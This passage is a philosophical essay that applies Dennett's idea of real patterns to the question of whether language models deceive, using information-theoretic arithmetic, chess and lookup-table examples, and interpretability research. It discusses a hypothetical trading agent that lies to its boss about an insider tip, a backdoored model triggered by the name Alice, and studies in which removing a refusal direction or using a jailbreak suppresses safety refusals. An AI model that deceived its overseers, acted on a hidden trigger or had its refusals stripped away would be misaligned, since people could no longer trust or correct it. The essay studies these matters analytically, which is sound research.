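The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off, and time passes in steps. At each step, every cell counts how many of its eight neighbours (including the diagonal ones) are on, and follows this rule:

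- If the count is two, the cell stays as it is.
- If the count is three, the cell is on at the next step.
- If the count is anything else, the cell is off at the next step.

Nothing in this world is random or hidden. Anyone who knows which cells are on now can work out every later state.

Some arrangements never change, such as four cells in a square. Three cells in a row turn into a column, then back into a row, and so on forever. The arrangement called a glider has five cells that are on:

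```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four steps, the glider's shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The rule does not mention gliders, or even movement, since cells only switch on and off where they are. But someone who knows about gliders can predict at once that after 400 steps this one will be 100 cells lower and 100 to the right. Getting the same answer by applying the rule to every cell of a 110-by-110 grid at each step would take about 4.8 million applications.

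The short cut predicts the glider's path correctly only if nothing gets in its way, whereas the rule for cells has no exceptions. For example, an arrangement called an eater can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Statements about gliders and eaters therefore need words like "usually", as Fodor said of laws outside physics.

Dennett then imagined a much larger arrangement, a chess program running on a general-purpose computer that can be built out of gliders and eaters. The writer William Poundstone estimated that one version of such a computer, which could also copy itself, would need about 10 trillion cells and a screen three kilometres across. An observer who didn't know what the arrangement was for would see a haze of dots, but one who knew it was playing chess could predict much of what it would do by working out the best move. Using the intentional stance in this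 way saves an enormous amount of calculation, but some predictions will be wrong because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

Some readers thought Dennett was implying that beliefs cause nothing, since only the cells cause anything. He replied that finding a predictive pattern like this is finding a causal power, which people can test by changing things. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and changing the colour of the lettering will matter less than changing what passers-by think it means. Likewise, if the trading agent's denial changes with what the boss knows but not with how the boss words the question, the description in terms of beliefs has identified something that affects the result.

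### How many bits a pattern saves

Dennett's test comes from information theory. In his example, a program prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. The program then flips the colour of each dot with some fixed probability. The test measures how long a message must be for someone else to reproduce the picture exactly.

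Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Dennett calls this message the bit map, and it works for any picture, including pure noise. A sender can instead describe the bars and then list the dots that break the pattern. Dennett says the pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the bit map.

The cost of the list depends on how many errors there are. If the program flips each of N dots with probability p, the best possible code for the errors needs on average:

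N × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 1% noise, for example, about nine of the 900 dots are wrong. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so a simple list of nine takes about 90. Since the order of the list doesn't matter, a better code can get this down to about 73. The formula gives these results for the noise levels in Dennett's pictures:

| Chance of flipping each dot | Bits to list the errors | Saving on the 900-bit map |
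|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Describing the bars themselves might add a few dozen bits to each total. At 25% noise the saving is still clear, and most people can still see the bars. At 50% noise, the same program drew the bars, but flipping half the dots at random leaves no visible pattern and no saving. So on Dennett's test, how data was produced does not make a pattern in it real. A model trained to deceive would not show a pattern of deception if its false statements were no longer related to any aim.

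But a pattern can be real without anyone noticing it. Dennett points out that if someone wrote the 900 dots as a string of base-16 digits, hardly anybody would see the bars, though the shorter description would still exist. People also often don't care which dots are wrong, so two pictures with 25% noise in different places count as the same pattern. Similarly, two models might count as the same sort of deceiver even though they slip up on different occasions.

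### A thousand decisions by one model

We can apply the test to deception with a made-up log of 1,000 decisions in which a model could have misled someone. The model did so in 200 of them. Suppose the receiver of the message already has a record of each situation and only needs to know which replies were misleading.

A plain list of labels takes 1,000 bits. Since only 20% of the replies are misleading, a more efficient code takes about 722 bits. This code amounts to describing the model as honest and then listing the exceptions, so any more interesting rule has to take fewer bits than it does.

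Suppose the rule "misleads when the truth would cost it its goal" gets 5% of the decisions wrong. Listing those errors takes about 286 bits, so the rule shortens the message if it takes less than 436 bits to state. The rule has 46 characters, including spaces, which take 368 bits at eight bits each. The total is 654 bits, a saving of 68. A longer log would strengthen the case, because the rule is stated only once and saves about 0.44 bits per additional decision.

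But the rule is short only because the receiver already knows what the model's goal is and when telling the truth would threaten it. Smith and colleagues noted that a language model's aims and beliefs are both in doubt, so an interpreter has a lot of freedom in choosing them. Suppose the log covers 200 conversations, and the interpreter makes the rule fit by choosing one of eight possible goals for each. Naming a goal takes three bits, so recording all the choices takes 600 bits, more than the rule saved. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter version of Dennett's test that accounts for this complexity. According to the website Geometry Matters, he argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

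The intentional rule must also compress the log better than rival rules do, not just better than a list of labels. One rival is "misleads when the message contains the word 'boss'". If that rule gets 8% of the decisions wrong, its errors take 402 bits. The intentional rule's errors take 116 bits fewer, but it does worse overall if it takes over 116 bits more to state, which it might well once somebody spells out the goal and the costs.

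For the Alice model, the keyword rule is clearly the better description. "Answers wrongly when the user is called Alice" is short and, if the training worked, almost always right. Adding that the model wants Alice to believe something false makes the description longer without making it more accurate.

But if the boss appears in nearly every situation where the truth threatens the goal, both rules will fit the log about equally well, just as "deceptive" and "playing a character" did for the labelled transcripts. Researchers then have to create situations for which the two rules make different predictions. Suppose they create 1,000. The truth threatens the goal in half of them, and the boss is mentioned in half of those and half of the rest. If the intentional rule still errs 5% of the time, listing its errors again takes 286 bits. The keyword rule is now wrong about half the time, so listing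 its errors takes the full 1,000 bits.

Even if the general rule clearly beat the keyword rule on one model's log, that would not be enough to defend the category, which has to cover many models. But if researchers had logs from ten models, the general rule might do as well on each log as a rule about that model's own keywords. Ten keyword rules of 150 bits each would take 1,500 bits. The general rule would take 368 bits once, plus perhaps 30 bits to name each model's goal, or 668 bits in all. There would then be a pattern across the models, and someone studying an eleventh could start predicting its behaviour after learning its goal. Whether real models are like this depends on whether deceptive behaviour in one setting predicts deceptive behaviour in another.

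### The same bars from two processes

Jerry Fodor believed that a pattern of beliefs is real only if it reflects a matching set of structures in the brain, perhaps sentences in a language of thought. He would explain the success of everyday psychology the way one would explain the dots: a tidy process produces perfect bars, and then noise partly hides them.

Dennett answered by making nearly the same picture with a different process. The new program began with five blurred clouds of black dots, densest where the middle of each bar should be. It then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. The clouds gradually sharpened into bars with fairly clean edges. Unlike the first program, which put in the edges and then blurred them, this one had no instruction to draw an edge.

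Dennett's two sets of pictures, made by different processes, are a small example of a category without a shared mechanism. One can tell the sets apart because the second process more often puts the edge of a bar one dot too far to the left or right. But Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both sets as bars with noise. Similarly, two models might both fit the rule about misleading people when the truth is disadvantageous, although only one contains anything like a plan.

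Whether ignoring the difference is wise depends on what one wants to predict. It matters very little to somebody who needs to know roughly where the black areas are, but anyone who needs the exact edges should find out which process drew the picture. Safety researchers often need to know the underlying process too, because a model with a plan and a model with a habit may behave differently in situations the tests did not cover.

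Dennett suggests that selection can preserve a pattern even when no tidy process lies behind it. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although no bird contains a statement of them, and a system that designs itself by trial and error may likewise settle on good rules of thought without representing them anywhere. This explanation is close to Block's account of what selection and design hold constant, and it is similarly weak outside the situations that shaped the system.

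### Whether patterns are too cheap

Critics complain that patterns are too easy to find. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, starts from a point of arithmetic. Take any set of measurements E and any pattern A of the same length. There is always some remainder R that makes this true:

E = A + R

So every set of data contains every possible pattern, with more or less noise. Scientists make use of this by treating the same variation as noise for one purpose and as a signal for another. In records of sea height, for example, oceanographers attribute a bulge at the equator to the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys to uneven gravity, and smaller variations to tides, winds and currents.

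McAllister argues that neither of Dennett's tests, compression and prediction, can distinguish patterns that reflect something in the world from patterns that do not. Suppose a real cause produces pattern P, and an invented pattern Q has no cause. An experimenter could change the other influences on the data so that Q compresses the measurements better than P. McAllister thinks prediction fails too, because any pattern is also present in new data with some amount of noise, and any noise level chosen as the cutoff for a real pattern would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

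Dennett could accept much of the argument about compression. He never said that only the best description of some data is real, and his picture with 50% noise is a case in which a real cause leaves no real pattern. McAllister asks which patterns are evidence of causes, while Dennett asks which ones people can use. The argument about prediction is weaker because there is a natural place to draw the line. A rule about misleading replies passes if it predicts new decisions better than someone could by knowing only how common such replies are.

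McAllister's argument does show that calling deception a real pattern achieves very little by itself. If every pattern is real, being real is no reason to prefer this one. Some pragmatists reply that a definition of "pattern" was never meant to identify the patterns worth studying, and that each science has its own methods for choosing them. The defence of the category then has to rest on how useful it is for prediction.

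Compressing past data doesn't guarantee that a pattern will continue to hold, as Goodman's "grue" shows. "Green" and "grue" fit the emeralds examined so far equally well, and which gives the shorter description depends on the language. With enough data, the choice of language matters less, because translating a rule from one language into another adds only a fixed number of bits. Even then, we can't infer from the length of the description alone which rule will hold in future.

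James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition in 2007 that makes prediction a separate requirement. As McAllister presents it, a pattern is real only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is projectible.
2. Some model encodes information about it more economically than the bit map.
3. No physically possible device could project it by using a simpler real pattern instead.

They measure economy by "logical depth", roughly the computation needed to produce the data from a compact description. The third condition matters most for deception. If a keyword predicts everything that attributing beliefs and goals predicts, and does so more simply, the pattern of beliefs and goals is redundant and does not count as real. The definition would exclude the Alice model's supposed wish to deceive and might keep the trading agent's.

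McAllister objects that the reference to physically possible devices relies on current physics, although the definition is supposed to settle what exists. He also thinks the third condition would allow only one real pattern in any set of data, for no stated reason. The second objection seems too strong. The sea's bulge at the equator is a simpler pattern than the tides, but nobody can predict the tides from it, so both could meet the condition.

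### When two observers find different patterns

Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones treats the series as bars with 33% noise. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated rule that errs only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that his simpler rule is quicker to use, so he can place more bets, and that both of them are getting rich.

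For the 900-dot picture, listing Jones's errors would take 823 bits and listing Brown's about 258. Brown's full description is therefore shorter as long as his pattern takes fewer than 565 extra bits to describe. Someone who has to decide quickly may still prefer Jones's simpler pattern, just as engineers use Newton's physics for most purposes although Einstein's is more accurate. So far the disagreement is about convenience, and both patterns are present in the picture.

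The case is harder when neither description is better overall. Brown and Jones now interpret a woman called Ella, and each attributes somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Both generally predict her well. When they disagree, whether about her ordering steak or lobster or even about a matter of life and death, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described what Ella really believes.

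This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model would deceive them. Two rules that each get 5% of the 1,000 decisions wrong compress the errors equally well, but their predictions could differ on as many as 100 of those decisions, and on any share of the decisions in a new setting. One rule might describe the trading agent as trying to please its boss and the other as trying to make money. Both could fit the log equally well but predict different actions if the boss ordered the agent to close a profitable position.

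Researchers can often respond by giving the agent that order. Dennett claims only that such experiments need not always decide between interpretations. He also insists that some interpretations are wrong, and that one can tell by the excuses they need. For instance, an interpreter might have to say that somebody thought a gun was unloaded because the bullets looked like foil-wrapped chocolates.

John Haugeland took up this problem in "Pattern and Being" (1993). Dennett treats a pattern both as an orderly arrangement of elements and as something an observer can recognise. Haugeland argued that because recognition can go wrong, there must be a standard for correct recognition that doesn't reduce to what the observer happens to see. He used chess as his model. People can recognise rooks and queens because they know what *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a paper on his view, calls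 the constitutive standards of the game. If players let a supposed rook move in any direction, it would not be a rook and they would not be playing chess.

An interpreter who calls a model deceptive therefore has to say in advance what a deceiver would not do. If the trading agent volunteers the tip when the truth puts it at a disadvantage and a lie would have worked, the interpreter must count that against the interpretation rather than invent a new goal to explain it. The same paper objects that Haugeland's account still makes objects depend too much on something like convention. But even a conventional standard, if researchers set it before they look at the results, prevents them from fitting the interpretation to whatever the model does.

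### Useful and real

One can also grant that talk of beliefs is useful but deny that it describes anything real. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics attacked the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were plainly real. Dennett responded by inventing the "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that fits around all the socks he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use. In his view, scientists take centres of gravity seriously because these centres help to describe real forces.

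The philosopher Richard Rorty held that such patterns exist only in the minds of the people who see them. Dennett asked how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett's own answer was that people have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but nobody has by betting on them. This is a good reply to the charge that people merely agree to see beliefs in one another, because if people who use a rule keep winning bets against people who ignore it, the rule has some basis outside its users' minds.

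Engel's *Le patternalisme de Dennett* (1995) argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett systematically avoided explaining how the intentional level relates to the physical ones. In the Game of Life this relation is fully known, and anyone can check how the rule for cells produces a glider. In people and language models it is mostly unknown, so an observer can see that a pattern has held but cannot predict when it will stop.

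Millhouse, who co-edited a book on Dennett's paper, sees more value in the approach. In the University of Arizona interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he notes that many people conclude that all scientific models are to some extent useful fictions, because they simplify and idealise. He thinks information theory can help show in what sense a simplified model is still about the world. For example, the rule about costly truths is false in 50 cases in the made-up log, but it still carries several hundred bits of information about what the model did.

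### Quasi-beliefs and observer-relative goals

Discussions of language models often stall on whether a model can really believe or want anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids the question with a stipulation he calls quasi-interpretivism. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desires the same way. Interpretivists such as Dennett offer this as an account of belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

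Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are enough for much safety research. An auditor who wants to know whether the trading agent will deny having a tip can ask whether it quasi-believes that the boss is unaware of the tip and quasi-desires to keep the boss unaware. Adding "quasi-" does not make these attributions easier to justify, because the auditor still has to find one scheme of interpretation that works across many situations, and language models can behave erratically. Chalmers thinks a consistent core is enough to support many such attributions, even if a model is too inconsistent in some areas to have quasi-beliefs there.

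He also argues that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model or the hardware. On this view, a pattern of deception would also belong to that entity. If the trading agent consistently tries to hide the tip in one conversation, that doesn't establish that the same model will do so in the next.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no objective measure of goals is possible. They examine a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues, who score how goal-directed a system is by how well one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues a given goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze. By assuming that the mouse wants cheese, one can predict its moves well if it keeps heading for the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

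Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so random wandering looks the same as determined pursuit. They also ask how anyone could tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Each added detail creates another possible goal, and the same moves often fit all of them. A second mouse makes the problem worse. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and models of such mutual guessing quickly become too large to compute.

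Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty. They discuss Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activations. Someone still had to decide which training examples counted as goal-directed and how finely to distinguish between goals. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

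They are right that the observer chooses which goals to consider and how finely to describe them, but this doesn't mean the observer also chooses the result. Once two people agree on the log, the candidate rules and the language for stating them, they can calculate which rule gives the shorter message. Another experiment could also resolve many of the puzzles about detail. "Wants to keep the tip from the boss" and "wants to keep the tip from everyone at the company" fit the same denial, but they lead to different predictions about what the agent will tell a colleague. If no possible situation would distinguish two goals, as with the black hole, the choice between them doesn't affect what anyone should expect.

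### What mechanisms add to a pattern

In 2026, linguists and philosophers argued about whether a grammatical pattern can be real in a language model if no mechanism neatly corresponds to it. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models do not replace linguistic theory but can teach linguists a good deal. They treat the structures that linguists describe as real patterns in Dennett's sense, which people and language models could share even though they work differently.

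Such patterns can be hard to see in raw behaviour. The small language model GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", although only the second is grammatical. The second sentence contains rarer words, so the gap does not show that the model has failed to learn grammar. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". GPT-2 nearly always gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in such pairs. A raw count of a model's false statements could hide a pattern of deception in the same way, since ignorance and careless reading also produce falsehoods. A better test would compare situations that differ only in whether telling the truth would disadvantage the model.

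In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman question this use of Dennett's idea. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's account of language, a simple theory of grammar describes something very messy underneath. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and they connect real patterns with modal structure, meaning what could or would happen as well as what does. This is a demanding requirement for deception, because a rule that sums up the trading agent's past denials also has to be right about what the agent would have said if the boss had known about the tip.

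Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Nearly everyone believes that the moon is not made of cheese, including people who have never thought about it, so there is probably no item in the head that consistently corresponds to the belief. Philosophers call this tacit representation. Attributing the belief still helps predict what people will say. Futrell and Mahowald expect grammatical structures to be like this in both brains and networks, and they point out that anyone who demands a circuit that carries out a grammatical rule exactly will not find one in either.

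Raphaël Millière (2026) is sympathetic to the idea of real patterns but expects more from interpretability. His commentary is subtitled "Language models implement algorithms to solve linguistic tasks", and Futrell and Mahowald say he thinks they undersell what researchers could learn about how a model solves a task. They agree that experiments that change a model's internal states are the most promising method, and mention one experiment that revealed shared structure behind related English constructions. But they doubt that the results will clearly show which algorithm is the real one. A sufficiently flexible method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there, as Méloux and colleagues' thousands of explanations for one tiny network would also suggest.

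The two sides are closer than they sound. If Futrell and Mahowald are right, researchers who fail to find a neat "deception circuit" have not shown that the pattern of deception is unreal. If Millière is right, researchers may still find out how the model produces the pattern, which would help with Engel's problem of knowing when the pattern will stop.

The log of 1,000 decisions gives a way to measure what such a finding would add. The intentional rule reduced the bits needed to encode the labels from 722 to 286, not counting those needed to state the rule, and treated 50 decisions as noise. Suppose researchers find an internal state that tracks whether the boss knows about the tip, and that sometimes fails to update in long conversations. If checking this state let them correctly predict 40 of the 50 exceptions without adding new errors, encoding the remaining errors would take about 81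 bits. The finding would be worth having if describing the state and how to read it took fewer than the 205 bits it saved. The intentional rule would still account for most of the reduction in bits, and the mechanism would explain many of the rule's errors. But if the state responded only to the word "boss", and predicted the other 950 decisions as well, talk of goals would be redundant for this model, as it is for the Alice model.

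## A chess program, a lookup table and what interpretability could find inside

A program can follow a pattern reliably without containing anything that corresponds to the pattern. So even if a model does follow the pattern of misleading people when the truth would keep it from its goal, an interpretability researcher might not find one internal state that switches on whenever it does so. Smith and colleagues give two examples, a chess program and a table of stored answers, which lack such a state for very different reasons.

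### A program with no item for its favourite attack

A discovered attack in chess is a move that shifts one piece out of the way so that a piece behind it attacks something. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and a bishop on d3, and Black has a king on g8, a queen on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The bishop stands between White's rook and Black's queen. If the bishop takes the pawn on h7, it gives check and opens the rook's path to the queen. Black has to deal with the check, and White then takes the queen.

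A simple chess program finds this move by brute force. It lists every legal move, every reply and every answer to each reply, and adds up the pieces won and lost. It then plays the move that gives the best result against the opponent's best reply. Say a queen is worth 9 points, a bishop 3 and a pawn 1. Black's best reply is to take the bishop, so the move scores:

1 − 3 + 9 = 7

The program needs only the rules of chess, the values of the pieces and the search procedure, none of which includes the concept of a discovered attack. An opponent who notices that the program often plays discovered attacks can use this to predict its moves. But a programmer who stepped through the code would find no variable that changes only when a discovered attack is coming. The score of 7 doesn't distinguish discovered attacks either, because a move that won the same pieces in another way would get the same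 score.

Dennett would call the program's representation of the attack tacit, like most people's belief that the moon is not made of cheese. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as the program's stored board stands for the position. It represents something tacitly if it has the information or disposition only through how it works as a whole. For example, suppose an agent's program starts drafting a denial only after checking that the boss has not received the tip. While drafting, it tacitly represents that the boss doesn't know, even if it never recorded the result.

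Tacit information can still be detected. Someone could train a classifier to recognise discovered attacks from the chess program's memory, since the positions stored there determine whether one is coming. But the recognition would happen in the classifier, and the program would never use the classifier's result.

The search explains why the pattern holds and when it will break, but it isn't a relevant mechanism in the earlier sense, because it also produces all the program's other moves. If the program looked only at its own move and the reply, it would count the lost bishop but not the captured queen. The move would score −2, and the program wouldn't play it. Setting the queen's value to zero would have the same effect. Either change would also stop the program from playing many good moves that aren't discovered attacks.

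Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in exactly this way. They offer the chess program as proof that a pattern in behaviour need not have a shared algorithmic cause. They add that a latent chain of thought, in which a model reasons in activations rather than words, might resemble such a search in some ways.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers list all the conversations of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

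If the programmers wrote the replies of a trader who hides tips from his boss, the lookup table would contain lies that fit what the boss knows at each point. Smith and colleagues imagine storing a model's answers in a hash table, which uses a scrambling formula to turn each question into an address. Similar questions then have unrelated addresses, so the addresses presumably contain no pattern that separates lies from honest answers. A monitor with access to the truth could still catch a lie without looking inside the machine. Editing an entry would remove only the lie stored there.

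The chess program can play a discovered attack in a position that nobody foresaw, because one process generates all its moves. The lookup table has no such process. Its lies form a pattern only because its programmers intended one, so a researcher would have to study the programmers to explain the pattern.

No one could build the full table. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is:

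(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. A table that reproduced GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would be even larger, because GPT-3 takes up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows roughly 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ inputs. Any table that someone could build would have enormous gaps, and Smith and colleagues point out that questioning would easily expose them.

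Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. That is a fair defence of an argument about a definition, but safety researchers only have to worry about systems that can exist. Those include partial lookup tables, since a model might memorise some false answers and compute the rest.

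Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument rules out one kind of processing but does not require all intelligent beings to work alike, so Martians whose minds differ from ours could still be intelligent. Similarly, one could deny that the table is a strategic deceiver without requiring all strategic deceivers to share a mechanism. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

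### Four ways an aim could relate to an algorithm

An intentional description, such as "the agent is trying to hide the tip", could relate to the algorithm inside a model in at least four ways:

1. One internal variable matches the aim, and the model deceives when that variable is active.
2. The aim consists of simpler states, such as a record of the tip, an estimate of what the boss believes and a preference about the outcome.
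3. The model has several redundant representations of the aim, perhaps for different wordings of the boss's question or as backups for one another.
4. The aim has no compact counterpart in the algorithm, and the pattern emerges from the working of the whole.

Researchers would see different things in each case:

| Relation | What a probe would show | What a circuit analysis would show | What an intervention would show |
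|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | The same probe works in many settings | Many paths lead into one state, and the lie follows from it | Changing that state alone switches deception on or off |
| Simpler states | Probes find the parts, which also occur in honest replies | Separate circuits meet where the model settles on a reply | Changing a necessary part stops the lie but also alters some honest behaviour |
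| Redundant representations | A probe trained on one route may miss lies from another | Different circuits do the same job | Removing one route changes little, but removing all of them stops the lies |
| No compact counterpart | A probe may work on familiar cases, with little reason to trust it on others | A general process such as search, or a computation that nobody can summarise | No change removes the deception and nothing else |

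The best-known candidate for a single variable concerns refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If x is the list of activations and r is a direction of length 1, researchers can remove the direction or add more of it:

removing: x′ = x − (x · r)r

adding: x′ = x + αr

Here x · r measures how far the activations already point along r, and α sets the strength of the push. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety across languages, removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. The study also describes later work that complicates this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found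 that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so they were related but distinct. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. This may be partly because the directions overlap, so that adding 10 units along one typically also adds 4 to 6 units along another.

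Removing directions had more varied effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. Refusal therefore involves more than one direction, although adding one works like a single control. It seems to have a shared component and more specialised ones, which puts it somewhere between the first and third relations.

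If deception consists of simpler states, a linear probe can fail even when it has access to everything it needs. Let b be 1 if the trading agent has recorded that there was a tip, and 0 if not. Let s be 1 if it is about to say there was one, and 0 if not. The agent lies when b and s differ. A linear probe that reads only these two values computes:

score = w₁b + w₂s + c

The probe should give a positive score to lies and a negative one to honest replies. For the two kinds of lie, this requires w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which together imply w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. For the two kinds of honest reply, it requires c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, which together imply w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and c can satisfy both. A probe would work if the model computed the mismatch somewhere, or if the researchers used a classifier that could combine the two values nonlinearly.

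A redundant representation is easy to mistake for a tacit one. If each of three routes is enough to produce a lie, the model will still lie after a researcher removes any one or two of them, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that none exists. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B form about 178 million groups of three. A failed search for a deception variable is therefore weak evidence that deception is tacit.

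### The strong feature hypothesis

Much interpretability research has assumed that what a model knows and does will break down into features that people can name. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an earlier essay by the chess paper's first author, Lewis Smith, challenges this assumption. It distinguishes the weak claim that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activations from the strong claim that all or nearly all of them are. If the strong claim is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Safety researchers could then check the catalogue for anything dangerous.

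Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak claim, but he thinks finding many such directions does little to establish the strong one. He also doubts that a longer list of features always brings more understanding. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining three colours with three shapes. Six features describe this fully, but a tool with room for more might list nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". With no limit on its size, the tool could list a separate feature for every piece of data, which would explain nothing.

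A second argument is that some features make sense only within a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times relies on a counter that may correspond to nothing in its input or output. A researcher who tried to interpret the counter by looking at the texts that activate it would probably fail.

Dennett makes the argument most relevant to deception. Suppose we say that someone chooses a legal chess move by consulting a chessboard in their mind. We then have to explain how they choose a legal move on the mental board, which is much the same problem. If every explanation appealed to another explicit representation, the explanations would never end. At some point, the system must simply be disposed to move knights correctly, without looking up a rule. Similarly, saying that a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it computes the feature.

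This argument shows that some of any system's knowledge must be tacit, but it doesn't show that deception is. A model could compute an explicit deception feature by tacit means, and a search for features might find it. The argument is a stronger objection to the claim that a model must be safe because a catalogue of its features includes none for deception.

Smith later decided that his essay had been too cautious and that its title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something still has to explain how the feature understands it. He came to think this regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that give each feature a meaning of its own. He found it more defensible to say only that directions are a network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but he was sceptical of that too. He thought tools that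 extract features are useful for exploring a model, but not for finding its true list of variables.

### Whether a belief needs something inside

Representationalists, unlike Smith and colleagues, think a belief requires an internal state that stands for its content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the view as also requiring that state to play the right causal role in the system. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have states that represent the world, but that it remains open whether models have beliefs and desires. Their main doubt is about stability, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it harder to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means.

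Their main example of representation is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained probes that read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations could have stored only the list of moves, with the probes computing the board from it, like the classifier in the chess example. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probes read a different board, for example with a black square turned white. The model's predictions generally changed to suit the altered board, so it must have been using the state that the probes read.

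Goldstein and Levinstein think these questions are easier for a representationalist than for someone who relies on behaviour. Behaviour provides more limited evidence about language models than about people, but researchers have complete access to a model's internals. This is a good reason to do the experiments, though researchers may not understand what they find.

If the trading agent's aim to deceive were entirely tacit, a strict representationalist would deny that it had the aim. The boss would still receive the same false denial, so a safety researcher would care less about whether the agent really intends to deceive than about when it will mislead someone again. But representationalists could fairly reply that the agent would still need some record of what its listener knows. Even the chess program, which has no item for discovered attacks, stores the board explicitly, and an agent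 with a tacit aim could likewise store the facts it works with.

### Explanations waiting in the network

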